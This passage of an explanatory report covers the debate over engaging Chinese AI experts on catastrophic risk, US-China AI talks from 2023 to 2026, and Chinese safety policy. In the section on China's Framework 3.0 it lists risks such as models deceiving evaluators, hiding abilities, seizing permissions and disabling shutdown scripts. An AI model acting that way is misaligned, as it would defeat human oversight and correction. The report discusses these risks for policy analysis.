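# The case for engaging Chinese AI experts on catastrophic risk, and its critics

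## Who argues for engagement with Chinese AI experts, and what they propose

The United States and China make the world's most capable AI systems. A loose group of Western analysts of China, AI safety organisations and Chinese institutions argues that leading Chinese scientists take the gravest risks of these systems seriously, and that Western experts and governments should discuss those risks with them. Critics doubt that the scientists' concern has much influence on the Chinese government, and some think talks would do the United States more harm than good. For years mostly specialists debated this, but it became a practical matter in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open an official dialogue on AI.

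*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to design a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or from *loss of control*, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. *Engagement* covers any exchange with Chinese experts or officials about these risks, from a public conference to a technical meeting between governments, whether or not it leads to a signed agreement. Diplomats call official dialogue between governments *Track I* and unofficial dialogue between experts *Track II*.

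### The advocates

Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, is among the best-known advocates of engagement. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a journalist, reads and speaks Mandarin, and has traced in detail how Chinese AI regulations move through the bureaucracy. His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer works on similar questions and co-wrote a 2025 study of CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China set up that year as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

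Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes English translations of Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. He does this because he believes Chinese researchers and commentators debate the technology largely in the open, but in texts that few Western policymakers can read.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is a Chinese participant in a largely Western debate. Besides its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, it publishes the English-language newsletter AI Safety in China and runs a platform that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. English-speaking readers get much of their evidence about Chinese opinion from Concordia, which also wants the dialogue to happen. That is no reason to distrust its translations, but it may influence which texts Concordia chooses to translate.

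Some Western advocates of engagement have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and counts catastrophic AI risk among its priorities. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, researched his essay *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* as a seasonal fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with links to the movement. Ding's early report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) came out of the Oxford institute where GovAI began. One funder on this side is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was recruiting grantmakers with a China background in May 2026. According to a job notice in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an edition of the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Coefficient created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre,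 and was likely to fund more work on the US and China. A fellowship or grant is a poor guide to what a researcher will conclude. Kimmel, for example, criticises the record of official talks, which he says turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues.

Several Chinese scholars also argue for talks. Around the May 2026 summit, Concordia collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China. It cautioned that these views were not government policy, although they help shape the domestic debate. The most specific proposals came from Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. All three work on international affairs, so their support for dialogue is evidence about China's foreign-policy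 community, not about what the scientists who build the models think.

### The two meanings of anquan

Much of the argument about what China wants depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Chinese policy texts use it in both senses. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on the two countries to "guard against safety risks" of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported the same remark as a call to address "AI security risks".

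The original Chinese is ambiguous. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on 中国经济网, the website of the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, welcomed the new US–China dialogue as a platform for 管控安全风险 (*guankong anquan fengxian*), which can be correctly translated as either "managing safety risks" or "managing security risks". An English reader will take "safety" to mean preventing accidents and keeping systems from escaping their operators. "Security" suggests hackers, hostile states and, in the Chinese setting, *content security*, which means keeping AI output within political and legal limits on speech. Even Sheehan, speaking English on ChinaTalk, called a new Chinese standards body the "AI safety security working group".

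Counting how often officials use *anquan* therefore proves little about their concern with catastrophic risk. The words around it matter more. In Shenzhen, Xi added that AI must always remain under human control, which suggests "safety" more than "security". The commentary likewise mentions malicious misuse and whether systems can be controlled, but it also includes disinformation and privacy breaches.

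### Four grades of engagement

Advocates ask for quite different things under the one name, and it helps to sort them by how much each side has to give.

*Reading and translating* Chinese work is the least demanding form of engagement, since it requires no permission from Beijing and transfers nothing to China. Examples include Ding's newsletter and much of what Sheehan and Singer publish.

*Expert dialogue* needs willing people on both sides and usually takes the form of Track II meetings, where scientists and former officials can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Concordia is most visible at this level. Its July 2026 forum in Shanghai brought together the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic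 AI risks in a similar setting, the Munich Security Conference, in February 2026.

*Technical exchange on testing* goes a step further, because the parties also share methods for probing a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Sheehan emphasizes this form of engagement most. He argued on ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones, partly because so much of their effort goes into complying with domestic regulation, and that the United States has an interest in improving those tests. China would still test its own models, for its own national security reasons, rather than jointly with the United States. He also conceded the main difficulty, which is that someone who learns how to test for a capability may learn something about how to build it. He therefore proposes sharing only relatively high-level information about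 testing.

Xiao and Cai also want exchanges on evaluation. Xiao would add scenario exercises, held jointly or in parallel, and work on shared terminology. Cai attaches a condition, saying in a remark quoted by Concordia's newsletter that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.

A *binding agreement* is the most demanding proposal, because each government would have to accept limits on what it or its companies may do. None of these advocates bases the case for engagement on reaching one. Sheehan has "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each side holds back because the other does, so such an agreement would be a bonus on top of better testing. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Sun comes closest to proposing a binding agreement. He suggests mutually acceptable red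 lines on AI in nuclear command systems, though he considers a total ban there unachievable.

Chris McGuire, a prominent critic of engagement, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". But he accepts a narrow dialogue if Washington combines it with maximum pressure through US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His disagreement with someone like Sheehan is about how much talks can achieve and what should accompany them, and it is much smaller than the public quarrel suggests.

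### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk that Beijing first met American proposals for AI safety talks with "a cold shoulder". It was unhappy about export controls, but changed its mind after deciding that talks had little downside. The two governments agreed to a dialogue after the Biden–Xi summit near San Francisco in 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It covered technological risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻.

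According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side remembers that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie judges that the session produced no meaningful progress.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Concordia's newsletter presents this statement as a product of the Geneva dialogue, which is hard to reconcile with Carnegie's verdict. The statement came after the dialogue, but that does not prove Concordia's reading. Gewirtz describes a separate effort to raise AI in talks between the two leaders, and between the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the foreign minister Wang Yi. The statement could as easily have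 come from that effort.

The talks then froze for two years, and this time the Americans were the reluctant side. Gewirtz, who served in the previous administration, says senior Trump officials mocked AI safety and did not want a dialogue about it. He attributes their change of mind to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that its maker, Anthropic, restricted access to it in April 2026.

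Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. That was an awkward place to begin, since Sheehan and Gewirtz had just agreed on ChinaTalk that China worried less than the United States about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, although they disagreed about why. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

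Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but he did not announce that the dialogue had been established until 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that, twelve days before the announcement, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models to train their own. China called the accusation groundless. Sun told Lim and Kok that such a system would require an admission of shared vulnerability but not strategic trust. They also cited a discouraging precedent from 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

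When Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments confirmed the dialogue, a further round in November and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), used "artificial intelligence". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

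Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told the Chinese state broadcaster that he understood the channel to be operating already. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan would have welcomed this agenda, which turned technical exchange from a think-tank proposal into a declared aim of the US government. Six days later the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

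After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

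### The case as three claims

The argument for engagement rests on three claims that its supporters often run together.

1. *The experts are worried.* Leading Chinese AI scientists believe that catastrophic risks are real, and do not merely say so to please foreign colleagues or their own government.
2. *Their worry affects policy and practice.* It changes what the Chinese state requires and what Chinese companies do before they release a model.
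3. *Engagement would reduce danger.* Talking would make a catastrophe less likely, after allowing for what it might give away or delay.

Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Scientists may be sincerely alarmed but have no influence. A government may act on the risks for its own reasons and gain nothing from foreign advice. Some levels of engagement also depend on the claims more than others. Translation is worth doing even if all three are false, because it is useful to know a rival's real opinions. Sheehan's exchange on testing could be worthwhile even if Chinese scientists were not alarmed, as long as Chinese laboratories test too little and would adopt better methods. A binding agreement would need a Chinese government willing to restrain its own companies and a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

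## Whether leading Chinese scientists fear catastrophic AI risks

Several of China's most eminent computer scientists have warned publicly that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, was therefore mistaken when he told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". The newsletter Logogram quotes him in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* as an example of what people assume when they cannot read Chinese. It is much harder to establish how many of the scientists' colleagues agree with them, or whether they have the same dangers in mind as Western researchers.

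### The scientists Sheehan points to

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that concern about extreme risks surfaced among China's elite scientists around 2020 and grew fast after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One of his earliest examples is Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a large AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He and his co-authors concluded that if a system keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human ability, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people take sufficient countermeasures. Western researchers had been arguing the same thing for years, but Sheehan considers the paper important because Gao sits on several of the government's scientific advisory bodies and was the only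 scientist to have led the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, through a study session on AI.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is even better known. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, before returning to China in 2004 to found an elite class whose graduates now run AI start-ups. Yao began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. That October he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warning that unchecked development could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

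Yao also helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI must not cross. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), Concordia AI's annual report, lists them as autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The Chinese signatories from outside universities included Fu Ying, a former diplomat; Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity.

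Sheehan gives professors so much space because he thinks they have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. Technology executives dominate the American debate. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to argue about policy in public, while the government fills its advisory bodies with academics and consults them as it develops policy. Gao and Xue have both held such posts. Scientists who are worried about AI can therefore raise their concerns with officials, but this does not mean that officials act on them.

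Sheehan also reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety, but Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Gao's view that AGI would be catastrophic without safeguards is consistent with thinking it is a long way off. But someone who holds both views has a reason to fund research and much less reason to accept limits on development now. Gao and Yao both take catastrophic risk seriously, but they would probably want different things from a dialogue.

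### What a count of papers can show

Concordia tries to measure concern by counting research. For its 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those about frontier AI, which it defined as large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. In the last six months of that period, Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 such papers a month, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months.

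Concordia identified the groups behind the work by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. It called a group "key" if at least one member appeared there on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. The previous edition listed 13 under a looser rule.

The numbers have grown considerably since then. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), citing the July 2026 edition, reports 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia now counts 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one paper in ten. If the definitions have stayed the same, monthly output has nearly quadrupled in two years, though the comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the later ones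 are for single months.

A paper takes months of skilled work, so the figures are good evidence that Chinese institutions now let people work on these problems, but weaker evidence of what those people believe. The research in the 2024 report includes watermarks for AI-generated text, deepfake detection, methods for making a model forget what it has learned, and defences against users who trick a model into breaking its rules. A researcher could work on any of these without being concerned about catastrophe, because companies want reliable products and regulators want clean output. One of the Shanghai laboratory's tests scores models on Chinese values such as harmony as well as on harmlessness. Researchers also tend to follow grants, and China's main science foundation had just invited its first applications for projects on aligning large models with human values.

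Some papers are better evidence of motive. A group at Tianjin University tests models for power-seeking and self-awareness, which is hard to explain by commercial need. A breakdown of the papers by topic would therefore be more useful than the total. Their share of all Chinese AI research would also be more useful, because the whole field has been growing.

The count can also understate concern. Nick Corvino, whose ChinaTalk essay EconoTimes cites, wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. A worried young researcher who cannot get a place in a university group or at the Shanghai laboratory may well build models instead, and would then not appear in Concordia's figures.

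### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Reading what individual scientists have said over many years takes longer than counting papers, but it is a better guide to what they believe. Logogram does this for three men who often speak about safety and get less attention in the West than some of their colleagues.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research laboratory. He is at least as hopeful as he is fearful about machines that surpass people. In a 2015 article about a coming "superbrain", he predicted that it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but acknowledged that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

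Huang also co-wrote the 2021 paper that Sheehan cites for Gao, and Logogram finds much of that paper confused. At one point it recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. The next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and says that only copying a whole human brain would work. The paper suggests that its authors had noticed the problem early, but it offers little evidence that they had thought hard about solutions.

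In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he argued for responding to powerful AI with stronger safeguards rather than by making AI less capable. But his own academy publishes little safety research.

Zhou Bowen began discussing the subject publicly later than Huang but has put far more resources into it. He is known for the "AI-45° Law", his view that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. His laboratory has one of China's largest groups of safety researchers and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by Zhou's plan to move from making AI safe to making "safe AI", because its main model, SafeWork-R1,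 seems to have been trained much like any other frontier model.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worries most about the systems people already use. He thinks that deep learning, the method behind today's models, is too fragile and too hard to explain or control, and that a new generation of AI must combine it with explicit knowledge. "We have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said in 2022. He meant that neural networks are hard to control even at a low level of intelligence, so anyone collecting Chinese quotations about loss of control could easily misread him.

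At that time Zhang also dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons, and considered deepfake fraud a more serious problem. Using AI to make weapons became one of the Beijing red lines two years later. On other occasions he has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and has said that the law should restrict such machines.

All three have spoken about the risks of superintelligence, so advocates can fairly count them as concerned. But they would bring different agendas to a meeting. Zhou is the natural partner for the exchange on testing that Sheehan wants. Zhang would also want to discuss reliability and fraud. Huang, who has for years predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045, might see less urgency.

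### Whether they mean it

Chinese experts also voice these fears to domestic audiences, which makes it less likely that they do so to reassure foreigners. Joint statements with Western scientists give some grounds for that suspicion, since they are drafted partly for Western readers. But most of Logogram's sources are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Concordia found similar cases. In late 2023 Gao wrote about the risk of human extinction in two newspapers, one under the Party's training school for officials and the other under its propaganda department. Zhu Songchun, who heads another Beijing AI institute, raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

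This answers the foreign-audience objection fairly well, but people can be guarded at home too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but cautions that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists. Logogram agrees that sensible people in China avoid contradicting the Party in public, and that some prominent figures repeat messages they have been told to promote. It adds that experts have a good deal of freedom on questions the leadership has not yet decided.

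If that is right, the date of a statement matters. Xi endorsed the principle that AI must always remain under human control in October 2023, and scientists have risked little by repeating it since then. The best evidence that the concern is sincere is therefore Huang's 2015 article, Yao's talks from 2020 and the 2021 paper, which all came before these men had such a line from the top leader to follow.

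Political pressure can also discourage Chinese scientists from voicing concern. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and, in the same essay, for tighter export controls on China. Within days, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times who said that both sides of the American slowdown debate wanted to contain China. A Chinese scientist who privately agreed with Amodei about the risks had good reason to keep quiet that month, so public statements may now understate how worried some scientists are.

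Vanity and money are more ordinary motives. Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety to join what looks like a global class of farsighted thinkers, and suspects this most of people who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it. Zhang Bo has a commercial interest as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. Neither motive proves insincerity, and plenty of Western safety researchers have built careers on their warnings. How people use the resources they control is better evidence of their concern, and by that standard Zhou's looks deeper than Huang's.

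### How common the worry is

The selection problem is harder to answer. Organisers of dialogues on catastrophic risk invite people who care about it, and those who think it is nonsense don't attend. Concordia itself attributes the Beijing red lines to a "small but influential group" of experts. By its count, only two of the eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China and the West since 2022 had focused on frontier safety.

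The sources of evidence also overlap. Yao, Xue and the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin appear on the paper with Hinton and Bengio, among the IDAIS participants, and in Sheehan's and Concordia's accounts of expert opinion. Gao's paper and Huang's paper are the same paper. A reader who comes across these sources separately may think the group is larger than it is.

Advocates can reply that they claimed only that *leading* scientists are worried. A Turing Award winner and the head of a major state-backed laboratory are leading scientists, and their views are real, however the guests were chosen. This is a fair defence of the modest claim, but it does not show that Chinese scientists in general fear catastrophe. That would require a good survey of Chinese AI researchers, and neither Sheehan nor Concordia relies on one. Their evidence consists of speeches, signatures, papers and policy documents,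 which show that some researchers are worried but not how many.

Polls of the general public are little help, because Concordia found none with a fully representative sample. It could report only one new poll in 2024, by the state-backed news site The Paper, in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of respondents were under 35, and the pollsters did not make clear what they meant by "loss of control". From the polls available, Concordia tentatively concluded that the Chinese public thinks AI could cause human extinction, but considers the risk controllable and expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

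Sceptics often cite this optimism. torre.news' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes high hopes for AI among both policymakers and the public, while many in the West worry about jobs or about humanity's future. The contrast on jobs is already out of date, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. He finds that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people and policy experts and, as far as he can tell, among senior officials. The public's mood is also weak evidence of what a few dozen senior scientists think, since they can be much more worried than the public, as Hinton and Bengio are in Canada.

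### Why the Chinese debate sounds different from Berkeley's

People in Beijing talk much less about human extinction than people in Berkeley, the Californian city where many AI safety organisations have their offices, and advocates of engagement accept this. Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, suggested to Thompson that the people building AI in the West took their expectations from the science fiction they read when young. But Logogram points out that Chinese researchers have read the same books, so this can be only part of the explanation.

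Different expectations about the technology probably matter more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans expect it to arrive suddenly, through software that improves itself. Slow progress would leave time to notice and correct problems, so scientists who expect it can reasonably be less worried.

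Chinese developers may be moving closer to the American view. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Zhipu's plan is in tension with the red line against autonomous improvement that its chief executive signed in Beijing, although the company could reply that training under human supervision is not autonomous. The plan at least suggests that the chief executive did not see signing as a promise to avoid work on self-improvement.

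Confidence in the state is another reason for calm. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo writes that China would probably respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. This would not reassure people who fear that the AI could copy itself elsewhere first, but it helps explain why the warnings sound remote and Western to many people in China. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans argue about safety against speed, while the Chinese argument is mostly about speed against the Party's control over information and society. She still finds a community in China that worries about frontier risks, though a smaller one.

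Some Chinese researchers fear AI for reasons other than extinction. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral in China, parts of which Irene Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He feels trapped in a "cruel arms race", because if he stopped working, other companies' models would still end his career. He most fears a future in which a few firms keep the best AI for themselves, and he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share it. He wants cheap and open models for everyone, which many Western safety researchers consider dangerous in themselves. A dialogue that started with extinction would not address his main concern.

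China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and some Western commentators concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree. They found that officials were mostly angry about how Amodei described China and said little about slowing down itself. They also found scepticism among technologists and policy experts, both about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, and they compare this to the reaction in the United States. Some influential members of the AI policy community told them in conversation of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response.

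Sheehan and Zhuang, who favour engagement, chose whom to talk to and summarised what these people said without naming them. Their informants also come from the policy community, not from among the scientists who build the models. But their account is believable, partly because it is not very flattering to their own side. They say plainly that the wider Chinese technical and policy community is "in no way embracing" a slowdown. A scientist can fear a catastrophe and still doubt that a pause would prevent it, especially when the person proposing the pause also wants to cut off the supply of chips to the scientist's country.

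## Whether that concern shapes Chinese policy and company practice

Since 2024 Chinese authorities have written about catastrophic AI risk in growing detail, but the tests a company must pass before launching a chatbot still deal mainly with content. Official documents therefore provide much stronger evidence than company practice that the experts' concern has had an effect.

### From the Third Plenum to Framework 3.0

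In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that set policy for the following years, called for an "AI safety supervision system". According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers took this as a hint that China would create an institute to test frontier models. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the phrase could also cover censorship, although it appears beside biosafety in a passage on public safety.

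Binding law has changed little since then. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, issued rules on generative AI in 2023 and then slowed down. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC now exerts influence through TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework every September.

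Sheehan described the first version of the framework, from 2024, as "super high level" and light on the risks that Western safety researchers discuss. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found much more in version 2.0, including concern about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. One passage concerns "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase here refers to dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, a form of misuse, though English readers could easily take it to mean an AI system escaping its operators. Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk that people involved in the framework told him these safety issues were on the agenda but that they had not yet decided what they thought about them.

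A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) took more definite positions. Its preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities, acquire computer permissions without authorisation or disable the script meant to shut them down. It also describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) launching unrequested cyberattacks because they help with a legitimate task. It warns that people with little technical skill can now misuse AI to mount complex attacks by giving it instructions in ordinary language. Its principles include research into internationally agreed rules for "catastrophic risks".

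The TC260 framework that contains these passages also calls innovation the "first priority", and its list of risks includes export controls by "individual countries" that cut off the supply of chips and software. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that the framework came out on 14 September 2026, the same day that the foreign ministry rebuked Dario Amodei over his essay. Chinese officials evidently saw no contradiction in warning about loss of control while rejecting an American's warning about it.

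None of the three versions is binding, so a developer that ignores the advice on shutdown resistance breaks no law by doing so. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called version 3.0 a guide that regulators can use as a "ruler" when they supervise companies. This gives it some weight, since Chinese companies have good reason to care about what the CAC expects.

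The more formal rules have been slower to address frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, deal with current harms and leave out emerging frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law later that year, but that it created no new legal requirements. It also reported that TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law and then give the State Council, its cabinet, the power to suspend work on exceptionally dangerous systems. He admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs such a law yet.

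### Institutions with expertise and little power

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, looks impressive on paper. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States has since blacklisted. Two bodies under the industry ministry are also members, one of them the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests models and helps write standards.

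The British and American institutes test models themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that CnAISDA was instead set up mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest suspect that Beijing backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions. In October 2025 they wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of China's main planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government supported it, but the exact relationship was unclear.

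CnAISDA does not appear to have become a testing agency since. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, still describes it as a network. He thinks foreigners ask the wrong question when they ask where China's AI safety institute is, because Beijing prefers to divide the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to evaluate frontier models, partly because it trains its own, but this also means it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

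Zhou Bowen, who runs that laboratory, gained a more direct way to influence policy on 20 March 2026, when TC260 created an AI safety working group and made him its chair. His deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

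Zhou's appointment is the clearest case of a worried scientist gaining formal influence over Chinese rules, but it is less certain what he can do with that influence. TC260's priorities for 2026, published two weeks after the appointment, were agent safety, guardrails, personal data, AI companions, and ways of grading applications and companies. Agent safety overlaps with loss of control, but the list has no item on biological weapons or on models that deceive their testers.

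### Colville's objection

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, argues that Western analysts have misunderstood what Chinese companies mean by safety. His main example is a December 2024 pledge by 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, to test their models for what the English version called "AI safety and security". Singer had cited the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

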